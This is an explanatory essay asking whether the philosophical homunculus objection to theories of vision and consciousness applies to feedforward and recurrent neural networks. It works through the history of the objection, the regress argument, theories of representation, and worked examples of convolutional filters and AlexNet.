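# Does the homunculus objection to theories of consciousness apply to deep neural networks with feedback?

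## The objection and the kinds of network in question

The homunculus objection is a criticism of theories of vision and consciousness that explain how a person sees by putting an image inside the head and, openly or not, something that looks at the image. *Homunculus* is Latin for "little man". If the little man sees, someone still has to explain how he does it, so the theory has only moved the problem from the person to him.

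Philosophers aimed the objection at theories of the brain, but it can also be raised about computers that recognize images. Both the brain and these computers turn an image into a series of internal representations. The philosopher Dennett and the neurologist Kinsbourne wrote in 1992 that the cortex responds to a visual stimulus in increasingly specific ways. In their description, some parts detect only that a stimulus has appeared, others respond slightly later to its shape, color or motion, and recognition of the object comes last. A network trained to label photographs turns pixels into representations of edges, then of textures and parts, and finally into labels such as "dog" or "bicycle". One can ask who or what sees the representations along the way in either case. Engineers can list every part and connection of the network, but no part on that list is called a viewer.

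In the simplest networks, signals run one way, from image to label, so there is a last stage, and anyone looking for an inner viewer will look there. In brains, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and some artificial networks do the same. It is much less obvious which stage counts as last in a system with loops, and it is an open question whether the objection is stronger or weaker there.

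### From Descartes to the Cartesian theater

René Descartes gave this warning in his *Optics* of 1637, translated in *The Philosophical Writings of Descartes*. He described taking the eye of a dead animal, replacing the membrane at the back with a white body, and watching a picture of the world form on it. He thought a similar picture forms in the living eye and passes into the brain. But he denied that people see by means of the picture's resemblance to the scene, "as if there were yet other eyes within our brain". He held that the movements that make up the picture act on the soul, and that nature has arranged for each kind of movement to give the soul a certain sensation. He had decent evidence that seeing doesn't depend on resemblance. A blow to the eye makes people see sparks in a dark room, and the picture in the eye usually contains ovals and rhombuses when people see circles and squares.

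Scholars disagree about whether Descartes heeded his own warning. The philosopher Anthony Kenny (2013), in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, thinks he did not, because he went on to explain seeing by the soul's encounter with an image in the pineal gland, a small organ on the brain's midline. Peter Slezak (2023), in *Spectator in the Cartesian Theater*, thinks he did. Slezak argues that Descartes understood that this sort of pseudo-explanation fails because of what it leaves out, and that people miss the gap because they fill it with their own ability to look at pictures. The *Optics* partly supports each reading. The soul in it does not inspect a likeness, so Descartes avoids the crude version of the error. Yet he also wrote there that the soul sees and the eye does not, and he explained how a soul gets from movements to seeing only by saying that nature ordained it.

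Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who published *The Concept of Mind* in 1949, supplied the regress used in the homunculus objection. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the idea that an act is intelligent because hidden theorizing guides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains that this theorizing can itself be intelligent or unintelligent. If intelligence always requires prior theorizing, then intelligent theorizing requires more theorizing before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle used a similar argument against a theory of perception on which seeing a horse race comes down to observing a private patchwork of colors. Observing anything involves having a sensation. If having a sensation also means observing a private object, that observation requires another sensation, and so on without end.

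Kenny gave the error its usual name in a 1971 essay, "The Homunculus Fallacy", though he meant something broader by it: the reckless use of words that apply to whole human beings, such as "sees" or "decides", to describe things not sufficiently like human beings, such as brains. Kenny did not consider this usage strictly a fallacy, according to *Homunculi, the Mereological Fallacy and Crypto-Dualism* (2014), but he thought it led people into fallacious arguments. Engineers often say that a network "sees" a stop sign, and the phrase does little harm unless someone offers it as the explanation of how the network recognizes stop signs.

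Kenny also finds nothing wrong with the expression "images in the head" if it means patterns that a neurophysiologist could observe and map onto features of the surroundings. In his view, the mistake is to add that these patterns are visible to the mind and that seeing consists in the mind's perceiving them. Whatever needed explaining in the human then "turns up grinning and unexplained in the shape of the manikin", he writes.

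The best-known image of the supposed inner place of display is Daniel Dennett's Cartesian theater, from *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He aimed the phrase less at Descartes than at materialists who had rejected the soul but still assumed such a place. He and Kinsbourne called this position Cartesian materialism, the belief that there is a center in the brain where everything comes together for consciousness. They argue that nothing in the brain's anatomy suggests such a center, and that positing one starts a regress. If a "conscious" subsystem takes over the work of Descartes' soul, either its activity remains a mystery or the theorist breaks it down into further subsystems, which start to repeat jobs that the rest of the brain was already doing. Dennett and Kinsbourne's alternative, the multiple drafts model, has no such center.

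Michael Tye, among other philosophers, replied that he knew of nobody who believed in the theater. Dennett answered that the picture influences even people who officially reject it. He defended Ryle in the same way in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, arguing that some mistakes lie just below the surface of reflective thought, where few people avoid them, though everybody can laugh at them once someone points them out. Forstmann and Burgmer (2021), in *The Cartesian Folk Theater*, tested 2,057 people across their studies and found that people think of consciousness as confined to a particular place and time in the brain's activity. This finding about folk belief doesn't show that any particular neuroscientist makes the mistake, but it suggests why people so readily imagine a final stage with someone waiting at it.

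### The regress and what makes it vicious

Without the history, the objection runs as follows.

1. According to some theory, a person sees a scene because an image of it forms inside the person and an inner viewer sees that image.
2. The viewer's seeing is itself a case of seeing, so it needs an explanation too.
3. The only explanation on offer is the one in step 1, which gives the viewer an inner image and a viewer of its own.
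4. The second viewer needs a third, and so on, and at no point does anyone learn what seeing consists in.

Step 2 holds only for a *viewer*, which is something that itself sees, in the full sense that needed explaining. A *reader* is any part of a system whose activity depends on a representation and puts it to use, whether or not it sees anything. For example, a printer reads an image file, but nobody thinks it sees the photograph.

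An endless series is not a problem in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that every natural number has a successor, and few people find this worrying. Its example of a more troubling regress is a bag of sugar that Anne borrows from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Each person can say who the bag came from, but nobody had any sugar to begin with, so the series doesn't explain why there is any sugar in the line.

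Some philosophers, including Ricki Bliss, take such cases to show that a regress can succeed as a local explanation but fail as a global one. It explains why each member of the series has some feature, given that the next member has it, but not why anything has the feature at all. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wanted to know. A theory of vision has to answer the global question of how seeing is possible, and saying that a person sees because a smaller one does would not answer it, even if that were true. The regress is vicious because every stage involves seeing and none explains it.

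A theorist who posits one inner viewer and stops there keeps the series of viewers finite but still hasn't explained how that viewer sees. Defenders of inner representations therefore try to end the series with something that performs a simpler task than seeing.

### Layers, filters and connections

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three if the image is in color). A layer is a stage of calculation that turns one set of numbers into another. In a convolutional network, a long-established type used for images, most layers do this with filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three. The computer lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products.

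A three-by-three filter might have weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right. Over a patch of even gray, the products of weights and pixel values add up to 0. Over a patch that is black (0) in the left and middle columns and white (1) in the right, they add up to 3. So this filter responds to vertical edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right. The computer applies the same nine weights at every position, and the resulting grid of sums, called a feature map, records where in the image such edges occur and how strong they are. For an image 224 pixels on a side, the map measures 222 by 222, because a three-by-three window fits in only 222 positions along each side.

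Typically the computer then sets the negative sums to zero. Without some such step, a stack of layers would be mathematically equivalent to a single layer. Each layer has many filters, say 64, and produces a feature map for each. The next layer's filters run over all 64 maps together, so they can respond to combinations, such as a corner where two edges meet. Each number in a second-layer map depends on a five-by-five patch of the image, and each number in a third-layer map depends on a seven-by-seven patch. The final layers turn the maps into one score for each category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

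A feature map is an image in Kenny's harmless sense, a pattern that an outside observer can match to features of a scene. Researchers often print such maps as pictures. Someone who sees the outline of a dog in the printout can easily assume that the network sees it too, an error that Descartes, according to Slezak, had already diagnosed.

These networks can have three kinds of connection. A feedforward connection carries activity from an earlier layer to a later one. A lateral connection links units within the same layer, where each unit computes a single number in a map. A feedback connection carries activity from a later layer to an earlier one while the network is running. In the diagram, the image enters at the left, and the straight arrows are feedforward connections. The small loop under layer 2 is a lateral connection, and the line over the top is feedback from layer 3 to layer 2.

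```
                           feedback
                         +-----------+
                         v           |
image --> layer 1 --> layer 2 --> layer 3 --> label
                       |   ^
                       +---+
                      lateral
```

Whatever one can reach from a given part by following the arrows lies downstream of it. A network that has only the straight arrows is a feedforward network, and it needs a single pass to label an image. Either of the loops makes it a recurrent network. It then has to run in time steps, since layer 2 cannot use the activity of layer 3 before there is any. For the layer in the middle of the diagram, each step looks like this:

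h₂(t) = f( W·h₁(t) + L·h₂(t−1) + B·h₃(t−1) )

Here h₂(t) is the activity of layer 2 at step t. W, L and B are the feedforward, lateral and feedback weights, and f is the operation that sets negative sums to zero. Without the terms in L and B, the formula describes an ordinary feedforward layer.

People easily confuse feedback with backpropagation, the standard way of training a network. During training, the computer compares the network's scores with the correct label and calculates an error. It then works backward through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts the weights slightly. These adjustments affect how the network responds to later images, and they stop when training ends. Run-time feedback changes the network's activity while its weights stay fixed. For example, layer 3's response to a photograph changes layer 2's response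 to the same photograph a moment later. A network can therefore get all its weights from backpropagation and still be purely feedforward, with no run-time feedback.

### Two senses of "conscious"

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "consciousness". Access consciousness is the availability of a content for report, reasoning and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. A driver who notices a red light has access to that content because they can mention the light, infer that the cross traffic has a green one, and brake. How the red looks to the driver is the phenomenal part. There is no agreed test for experience, but an engineer can look for something like access in a machine by tracing which other processes use a given output. If a camera network's score for "red light" drives both the brakes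 and a spoken warning, the machine has at least a little of it.

The homunculus objection cannot fill that gap, because it tests explanations of a system, not whether the system is conscious. People see, but a theory that explains their sight by a little man inside the head fails the test. A complete account of how a network gets from pixels to "bicycle", with no inner viewer, would pass but leave open whether the network experiences anything. The objection therefore doesn't support the argument that a network cannot be conscious because nobody inside it is looking at the feature maps, since nobody inside a human head is looking at the activity of the visual cortex either.

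## The argument that a viewer must come after the image

The homunculus objection treats an inner viewer as a mistake, but people can easily persuade themselves that there must be one. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Homunculus Fallacy* says they usually reason that the retina records an image, the optic nerve conveys it, and the visual cortex transmits it to the rest of the brain, which "sees" everything. In this account, the viewer comes after the image because it has to receive the image from somewhere.

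No author seems to have set out this reasoning in full, but writers on perception hold or discuss most of its parts. A reconstruction looks like this:

1. When someone sees a thing, an image of it forms inside whoever is seeing.
2. The image does nothing for its owner unless something takes it in.
3. Whatever takes the image in has to receive signals from it, so it lies downstream of the image.
4. Whatever takes the image in must itself see.

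So anyone who sees has a viewer that comes after the inner image. By premise 4, the viewer also sees, so premise 1 applies to it too, and the regress begins. Without premise 4, the chain stops after one step, because premise 1 applies only to things that see.

Lehar (2003), in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, defends premise 1 and gives a reason for premise 3. Light from a page reaches the brain only through the retina, so the earliest thing a person could experience is the information at the retina or something downstream of it. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, rejects premise 2, which he finds throughout neuroscience as the belief that signals in the nervous system lack meaning until something examines them. Hardly anyone argues for premise 4, but people assume it when they end their account with the word "sees".

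The first three premises require only that something reads the image. The barcode on a cereal box, for example, is useless to a supermarket until a scanner reads it, and the scanner must receive light from the bars, so it is downstream of them. The scanner converts the bars into a product number without seeing a cereal box, and it doesn't need a smaller scanner inside it to do so.

The argument is tempting because "takes in" has two meanings, but neither makes both premise 2 and premise 4 believable. If it means "responds to and uses", premise 2 is plausible but premise 4 is false, because scanners respond to things without seeing them. If it means "sees", premise 4 is true by definition, but premise 2 means that an image is useless unless something sees it, which nobody has shown.

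Premise 3 is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires the reader to come after the image but not to be at a final stage. In a network with feedback, layers 2 and 3 are each downstream of the other, so each can read the other.

Anyone who accepts all four premises must conclude, without examining any network, that no finite feedforward network can see, whatever it does. Suppose a network has ten layers and the image is in layer 4. The viewer can then be made only of the six later layers, the viewer inside it must be made of fewer, and soon there are no layers left for another viewer.

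### Homunculi with less and less to do

The psychologist Fred Attneave wrote a defense of homunculi in 1961, which Nizami quotes at length. Attneave reasoned that a homunculus, if there is one, must consist of neurons, and that a regress starts only if "we try to make the homunculus do everything". He would allow a series of nested homunculi, provided that each had an outer layer of functions that the next smaller one lacked. He also proposed that for any behavior there is at least one neuron that "decides" whether to start it, so there might be as many homunculi of this sort as there are coherent patterns of behavior.

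Such a series has to end. Write F₀ for the set of functions that the whole person performs, F₁ for those of the first homunculus, and so on. Attneave's condition is that each set properly contains the next:

F₀ ⊃ F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ …

Each step removes at least one function from F₀, so if F₀ has n functions, there can be at most n steps. But the series can end without explaining seeing. If the functions are detecting edges, judging distance, recognizing faces and seeing, a theorist could remove the first three and be left with an innermost homunculus whose only job is to see. Attneave's scheme helps only if seeing itself divides into simpler jobs.

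In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett tried to show how such a division might go, using artificial intelligence as his model. A programmer who wants a computer to understand something breaks the problem into smaller ones, such as recognizing, distinguishing and ignoring, and keeps breaking those down until the remaining tasks are obviously mechanical. Each stage is like a committee of homunculi, and each member is itself a committee of less clever ones. The functionaries at the bottom only have to pick the larger of two numbers, so a machine can replace them. If the program works, Dennett argued, its author has discharged all the homunculi.

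Dennett added that in vision, the more interpreting the earlier stages have done, the simpler the user of the resulting representation can be. Networks that label photographs fit this description well. A reader that started from the pixels would have to do everything the network does to reach "bicycle", but a reader of the final scores only has to find the highest one, which is close to the job Dennett gave his lowest functionaries.

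Nizami thinks that both schemes fail. He takes a homunculus to do everything for its host that a mind does, so each must be as capable as the one around it. He concludes that Attneave and Dennett have redefined the homunculus and assumed the regress away. But they deny that each homunculus must match its host, which is a strong form of premise 4. If only a full mind counts as a homunculus, they can drop the word and say that the brain contains none. Nizami's better objection is that describing a hierarchy of simpler parts doesn't show that seeing breaks down into them. A working network supplies such a breakdown for labeling photographs, but Attneave's essay, which Nizami calls remarkably vague, doesn't supply one for human vision.

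Two of Nizami's other arguments concern the nesting of homunculi. He argues that if a homunculus controls two functions and a smaller one inside it controls one of these, the outer one really controls only the other, and that the same holds at every level above. This is consistent with Attneave's proposal, since he wanted each homunculus to add only what the one inside it lacked. Nizami also objects that neurons lie next to each other, never inside each other. But the nesting could be organizational, as in an army, where platoons belong to companies even though they stand side by side. Nizami considers this comparison and denies that a chain of command can replace nested homunculi. However, Attneave said that he was only classifying functions, and an organizational chart is enough for that.

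The bottom of Dennett's hierarchy is harder to defend. The philosopher Joseph Margolis, whose 1980 critique Nizami takes up, argued that even the stupid homunculi do work that involves purposes. Nizami similarly remarks that answering yes or no is making a decision, which is something whole human beings do. One can reply that a circuit comparing two voltages "decides" only figuratively, since an engineer can describe everything it does without that word. This reply seems right for comparing numbers, and so for choosing a label. It doesn't follow that enough comparisons would amount to visual experience, and Dennett's account of committees gives no independent reason to think they would.

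### The front of the brain looking at the back

*The Unconscious Homunculus* (Crick and Koch, 2000) keeps the idea of a homunculus but questions whether it is conscious. Crick and Koch suggested picturing the front of the brain as "looking at" the sensory systems, most of which are at the back. Everyone thinks of themselves as someone inside looking out, and they would be surprised if such an overwhelming illusion reflected nothing about the brain's general organization.

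They held that this division of labor leads to no infinite regress, and they cited Attneave in support. The sensory areas at the back build detectors for such things as orientation, motion and faces. The front receives their results, so it doesn't need a second visual system to repeat the work.

Crick and Koch also drew on the linguist Ray Jackendoff, whose theory implies that people are not directly conscious of their thoughts but of the sensory form those thoughts take in the imagination, such as words heard silently. If so, much of the activity at the front of the brain could be unconscious. The part of the brain that does the looking would then simply be a reader, and premise 4 would be false of it. Crick and Koch acknowledged that there was no consensus on this.

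They had a rough test of how much work a reader has to do. A single layer of artificial neurons could not recognize a face from the activity of the retina, but it could reliably signal "face" or "no face" from the activity of the appropriate part of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They called a representation that passes this test explicit, and thought that people cannot consciously perceive an aspect of a scene without an explicit representation of it. Some people with brain damage, for example, lose the perception of color or motion but keep most of the rest of their vision.

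This stops the regress but does not explain the experience. They thought an explicit representation was necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and that reaching the front of the brain might also be required. They did not explain why that would make any difference to experience. They had deliberately put off the question of how the redness of red arises, hoping it would become clearer once researchers had found the neural activity that goes with it. Nizami also charges them with reintroducing the homunculus in 2005, when they compared the claustrum, a thin structure deep in the brain, to the conductor of an orchestra. That charge succeeds only if the claustrum must itself experience what the whole person experiences.

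### Pictures and what scans them

Lehar wants to keep the inner picture. He holds that the main function of perception is to build a three-dimensional replica of the surroundings inside the brain, and that the world people seem to see around them is this replica. He concludes that a person's real skull lies beyond the farthest things they can see. He finds this incredible, but less so than the alternative that people somehow experience objects directly, beyond their own eyes and nerves. He argues that dreams and hallucinations prove that a brain can produce a vivid spatial scene when no such scene is in front of the person.

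Lehar supports the idea of a replica in the brain with a principle that Georg Elias Müller stated in 1896, that an experience cannot contain more information than the brain state that encodes it. People experience solid objects laid out in space, so by this principle the brain must encode that layout. Lehar uses this argument against Dennett, and against Pessoa and colleagues, who argued in 1998 that a brain can produce the experience of a filled-in colored surface without representing the surface point by point.

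Müller's principle shows that the information must be in the brain, but not that it must have the form of a picture. In an analogy that Lehar discusses, the psychologist Max Velmans compares the brain to a videotape, which stores a scene as magnetic patterns that look nothing like it. Lehar answers that there are no images until a machine reads the tape and displays them on a screen, and he thinks the brain needs something comparable to the screen. But a screen is useful to people because they look at it. If the brain's screen also needs someone to look at it, Lehar's answer reintroduces premise 4.

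Lehar can avoid this with his theory that experiences are identical to physical patterns in the brain. If they are, nothing needs to look at the pattern for the experience to occur, so premise 2 fails for experience. Some theories of feedback also hold that experience doesn't require anything further to read the pattern. But if no viewer is needed, the television is a poor comparison, and Lehar must explain why a pattern in the brain is an experience when the glow on a television screen is not.

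A spatial layout can also be useful to something that doesn't see. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s in connection with mental imagery, or picturing something with one's eyes closed. Kosslyn et al., in *Demystifying imagery*, compared mental images to displays that a computer program produces on a screen from stored data. Interpretive mechanisms, which they called a "mind's eye", sort the display's contents into categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Quasi-Pictorial Theory of Imagery, and its Problems* illustrates the theory with the question of whether a fox has pointed ears. A person retrieves a description of a fox from long-term memory and uses it to construct an image in a "visual buffer", where the mind's eye examines the ears.

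The phrase "mind's eye" sounds like an admission that there is a viewer. The evidence, however, requires much less. In one kind of experiment, people memorized a map, focused on one place in their image of it and then looked for another. The encyclopedia article *Imagery, Mental* reports that their reaction times rose in a straight line with the distance between the two places. A short program can produce the same result. Store the map as a grid of numbers, with a special number for each landmark. Start at the hut and move one cell at a time toward the lake, checking each cell for the lake's number. If starting takes a milliseconds and each move takes b, then a distance of d cells takes

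T = a + b·d

milliseconds. The program never has to do more than compare two numbers and move to a neighboring cell. It does need the grid, or something equivalent, because "neighboring" has to mean something. A convolutional filter depends on layout for the same reason.

The program may also draw its grid on a monitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Mental Imagery* explains that this drawing is for human spectators and that the computer's own mind's-eye function has no access to it. The function works on an internal grid that is a picture only in a functional sense, meaning that a cell's neighbors are the cells the program can step to from it, wherever the machine physically stores them.

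Zenon Pylyshyn, the chief critic of picture theories, thought that the mind stores images as descriptions. But the objection that someone must look at a mental picture applies equally to descriptions, since someone would have to read them. Both formats need something to read them, but it doesn't have to be a viewer. The homunculus objection therefore cannot settle which format the brain uses, which was the main question in the imagery debate.

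Pylyshyn's (2003) subtler worry was that picture theorists explain imagining by appeal to seeing. On his account, they assume that a pattern of activity on the surface of the visual cortex underlies a mental image and that the visual system then interprets this pattern. This explanation is legitimate as long as someone else explains seeing without an inner picture and an interpreter. A theorist who also explained seeing by an inner picture and an interpreter would have explained neither. Pylyshyn (2002) noted in *Mental imagery* that many researchers had come to doubt the picture view of vision, but that the picture view remained nearly universal in the study of imagery.

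### Meaning that depends on a consumer

Even a simple reader raises a question about meaning. When a network labels a photograph "dog" because that label has the highest score, what makes the score about dogs? John Searle thought that a machine without a homunculus performs no computation and is only an electronic circuit. Nizami agrees, and counts the programmer who writes the program and reads its output as the computer's homunculus. If Nizami is right, every reader inside a network gets its meaning from a viewer outside it.

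Some philosophers think that use can supply the meaning instead. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, introduce their view with a problem that Jerry Fodor raised. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light can also trigger it. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and does not misrepresent the horse. On that account, no state could ever misrepresent its cause.

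Ruth Millikan answered in 1984 that what a state represents depends on its function, which comes from how such states helped guide successful behavior in the past. Landau and Keren emphasize that this function depends partly on the downstream systems that consume the state. For example, suppose a camera uses a neural network to open a flap for the family dog. Its designers kept adjusting the network until one unit's activity opened the flap for the dog and nothing else. If a horse at dusk triggers the unit, the flap opens in error, because the latch is supposed to respond to dogs. The latch, as the consumer, helps give the unit its meaning even though it cannot see dogs or recognize them.

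A familiar objection to Millikan's view comes from Donald Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of a living person. This Swampman would walk and talk like anyone else, but on Millikan's account his brain states would represent nothing because he has no evolutionary history. Nicholas Shea accepted in 2018 that Swampman's states would lack definite content at first, but argued that they could acquire it as he learned from feedback and settled into successful ways of acting. Shea's argument matters for networks because they are trained but have no evolutionary history.

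Consumer accounts strengthen premise 2, because they imply that an inner state without a consumer would represent nothing, as well as being useless. They also support premise 3, because a consumer must receive what it consumes, but they do not support premise 4. Millikan and Shea require only that the consumer's response help the system succeed. This avoids the regress of understanding that might replace the regress of seeing if a consumer had to understand a message to use it. More drastically, the physicist Szangolies draws on work by John von Neumann to propose removing the split between a representation and its user.

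Researchers who study networks often use the word "representation" without mentioning consumers, the components that use the activity. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), according to which large models converge on a shared picture of one underlying reality. To test this, researchers measure how similar one model's activity is for each pair of inputs, do the same with another model, and check whether the two sets of similarities match. Landau and Keren object that matching similarities cannot show what any of the activity represents. Two networks might each have similar activity for dogs and wolves, while later layers in one use this to identify species and later layers in the other use it to warn of danger. To find out what the activity represents, researchers have to trace which components use it and for what.

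Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three notions of representation that such disputes often conflate. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it. In a stricter sense, the information must also be useful and in a format that something could use. In the strictest sense, the system must actually use it. Baker and colleagues think each notion suits some research, so premise 2 is false of representations in the loosest sense and true of them in the strictest.

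How easy a format is to read depends on the reader. The retina's signals contain information about what object is in view, but extracting it takes most of the visual system, much as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. Information in an easy format may still go unused. In one example, a network learned only to sort objects into categories, yet a simple decoder could recover the objects' pose from its middle layers. When researchers attach a decoder, including one that reconstructs whole images from a layer, they supply the reader themselves, so the decoder's success doesn't show that the network contains a reader of its own. Interventions give better evidence that a system uses the information. When researchers altered activity in a motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains, the monkeys' judgments about the direction of moving dots changed, so something downstream was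 using that activity.

### A proof that there is a last perceiver

Singh (2025), in *Which Consciousness Can Be Artificialized?*, claims to prove that a chain of readers has a last member in a suitable artificial system. Singh divides perception into pairs of a percept, which presents information, and a perceiver, which takes it in. The roles are relative, so the eye is the perceiver of changing patterns of light, while the primary visual cortex is the perceiver of what the eye delivers. Singh's evidence for the second pair is that electrical stimulation of this part of the cortex can produce visual experiences without the eyes. Such experiments show that cortical activity can be enough for an experience when the rest of the brain is in place, but not that the cortex looks at anything. Singh's relative perceivers could just as well be called readers.

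The proof uses set theory. Singh writes L(S, q) for a unit in which the perceiver q perceives everything in the set S. The construction begins with nothing, and each new level contains a unit for every set of units from the level below. One unit ranks at or below another under this condition:

L(S₁, q₁) ≤ L(S₂, q₂) if and only if S₁ ⊆ S₂ and q₂ perceives S₁

A chain is a collection of units in which this relation ranks every pair, and an upper bound is a unit that ranks at or above every unit in the chain. By Zorn's lemma, if every chain in an ordered set has an upper bound, the set has a maximal element, one with nothing above it. Singh assumes that every chain has an upper bound and infers that there is a maximal unit. Singh calls that unit's perceiver the "terminal perceiver" and offers it as a candidate for machine consciousness.

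The construction itself provides something above every unit. Take any unit u = L(S, q). It cannot be among its own percepts, because those come from earlier levels. Now form the larger set S′ = S ∪ {u}. Since S′ contains only units that already exist, a later level has a unit L(S′, q′), and this ranks strictly above u. So no unit is maximal. Repeating the step through all the levels gives a chain without an upper bound, which means that the theorem's assumption is false of Singh's own hierarchy. (The hierarchy is also too large to be a set, as Zorn's lemma requires.)

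This is the homunculus regress in mathematical form, because any perceiver, together with what it perceives, can become a percept for another perceiver. Singh includes an axiom to rule out infinite regress, but it excludes only an endless chain from a unit down to its percepts, then to their percepts, and so on. The homunculus regress goes in the opposite direction, from each viewer to the next one behind it.

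Singh's conclusions are more modest than the phrase "existence of machine consciousness" suggests. Singh does not try to explain subjective experience and leaves feedback as a possible extension of the model. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that an abstract ordering has a top. An engineer would still have to find out whether any real network has a part that corresponds to that top.

### Leaving out the viewer and leaving out experience

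Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, uses the term "homunculus problem" for the difficulty of avoiding two failures in a theory. The theory may rely, openly or not, on a smaller part that is really a whole agent, or it may avoid this but leave no place for subjective experience.

His example is a well-known illusion in which a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Two squares, marked A and B, are exactly the same shade of gray, but A looks much darker. People who learn this believe it, but A still looks darker to them. The natural explanation, that the brain shows them a false picture they have learned not to trust, requires a homunculus to watch the picture. A simple model of the brain as a system that estimates probabilities has no homunculus, but its single estimate can represent only that the shades differ, that they match, or that the answer is uncertain. None of these describes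 someone who is certain that the shades match and still sees a difference.

A model with two readers does better. One process compares the squares as surfaces, allowing for the shadow, and represents A as darker. The other uses a measurement or the explanation of the illusion and represents the squares as matching. Speech can draw on either result, so the person can report both without anyone inside having to look at a picture. This accounts for what people say about the illusion but not yet for introspection, because the model cannot classify the first result as how the squares look and the second as knowledge.

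Demski sets aside the question of how matter could give rise to experience and asks only for the kind of account a neuroscientist might give. He also rejects the common idea that people never observe objects, only the raw data of the senses. The optic nerve carries a compressed version of what the retina registers, and the visual cortex processes this further before passing it on. Anyone who picks one of these stages as the place where observation happens has to explain why it doesn't happen at the stage before or after.

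## What reads the image in a feedforward convolutional network

Researchers can list every stage of a feedforward network and every operation that uses that stage's results, so anyone who suspects that the network contains a viewer can check the list for one. In a brain, researchers can only partly trace which areas use the activity of which others.

One formula covers most of the list. At row i and column j, filter k of a convolutional layer produces the number

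hₖ(i, j) = max( 0, bₖ + Σ wₖ(c, m, n) · x(c, i+m, j+n) )

Here x is the layer's input, a stack of maps numbered by c. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue versions of the photograph. The sum runs over all the maps and over the rows m and columns n of the small window that the filter covers. Training sets the weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, called the bias. Rectification turns negative sums into 0. If the bias is −2, the weighted sum has to exceed 2 before the unit's output rises above 0, so the bias sets a threshold.

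### Finding an edge in five pixels

Suppose an image is a single row of five pixels, [0, 0, 1, 1, 0], showing a white bar on a black background. The network has one filter, [−1, 1], with no bias. It rectifies the filter's outputs and then pools them. Pooling is a common step that keeps only the largest number in a region, here the whole row. An output unit then compares that number with a threshold.

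| Representation | What reads it | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1, 1, 0], the brightness of each pixel | the filter, at four positions | subtracts each pixel from the one to its right |
| [0, 1, 0, −1], the changes in brightness | the rectifier | replaces negative numbers with 0 |
| [0, 1, 0, 0], the places where the row gets brighter | the pooling unit | keeps the largest number |
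| 1, the largest increase anywhere in the row | the output unit | turns on if the number is above 0.5 |

An engineer can label the output unit "a left edge is present" because it turns on when the row contains the left edge of a white bar. The operations in the table are only weighted sums and thresholds. Max pooling can also be built from sums and rectification, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a).

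Each reader also discards some information. The filter discards the overall brightness, so [5, 5, 6, 6, 5] produces the same differences. The rectifier discards the right edge of the bar, and the pooling unit discards the position of the left edge. If the bar moves one pixel to the left, the rectified row becomes [1, 0, 0, 0], but its maximum is still 1.

If every pixel is either black or white, there are 32 possible rows of five. Only one of them produces the differences [0, 1, 0, −1]. Six produce the rectified row [0, 1, 0, 0], and 26 produce the final 1 from the pooling unit, so anything after that unit receives the same input for all 26.

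The first three premises of the argument for a downstream viewer hold for this network if "image" can mean any representation of the row. A representation forms at each stage. It would have no effect if an engineer disconnected the next stage, and the next stage has to be downstream to receive it. But the fourth premise, that whatever receives the image must itself see, is false of every reader in the table. The pooling unit can find the largest number in the rectified row without an inner picture of the row, so no regress begins.

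Larger networks compute the same kind of sums, but more of them. AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, has five convolutional layers, three further layers and about 60 million adjustable numbers. Each of the 1,000 units in its last layer adds up 4,096 weighted numbers to produce a score for one category. None of these units contains a smaller AlexNet, as each would have to if every reader did the whole network's job.

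*Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues, 2016) bears on whether a chain of simple readers is enough to recognize real objects. It compared eight deep networks with 26 people at sorting pictures into airplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships, with the objects' size, position and rotation varied over seven levels. The people saw each picture for 25 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 25 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to stop feedback in their brains from contributing.

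When the objects varied little, shallow networks could do better than both the deep networks and the people. When the objects varied more, a network needed more layers to match the people, and at the highest level of variation the deepest network outperformed them. This supports Dennett's idea that a hard task can break down into easy ones, since the extra layers let a simple reader at the end sort the pictures. That reader was a separate classifier that the researchers trained on each network's activity. But the people only had to choose a category, so the experiment did not test whether a network could match anything else about their vision.

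The chain ends in a set of scores. On consumer accounts of representation, something may have to use the scores for them to mean anything, but a latch on a dog flap would be enough. If a person reads the label on a monitor instead, they see it only after the network has finished, so their seeing doesn't explain how the network got from the pixels to the label.

### Whether any layer holds an image

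AlexNet takes an image 227 pixels on a side. The first layer's maps are 55 by 55, and later maps shrink to 27, 13 and finally 6 on a side. Each number in the 6-by-6 maps depends on a patch of the image 195 pixels wide. The next two layers have 4,096 numbers each, which aren't arranged in rows and columns.

The early layers hold images in the functional sense from the debate about mental imagery, because the arrangement of their cells affects later processing. A filter combines each cell with its neighbors, so if someone scrambled the cells of a 13-by-13 map, the next filter would combine the wrong ones. The order of the 4,096 numbers that reach the final layer doesn't matter in this way. An engineer could shuffle them, reorder the weights applied to them to match, and no photograph's label would change. So the layer that produces AlexNet's label never receives anything laid out like a picture.

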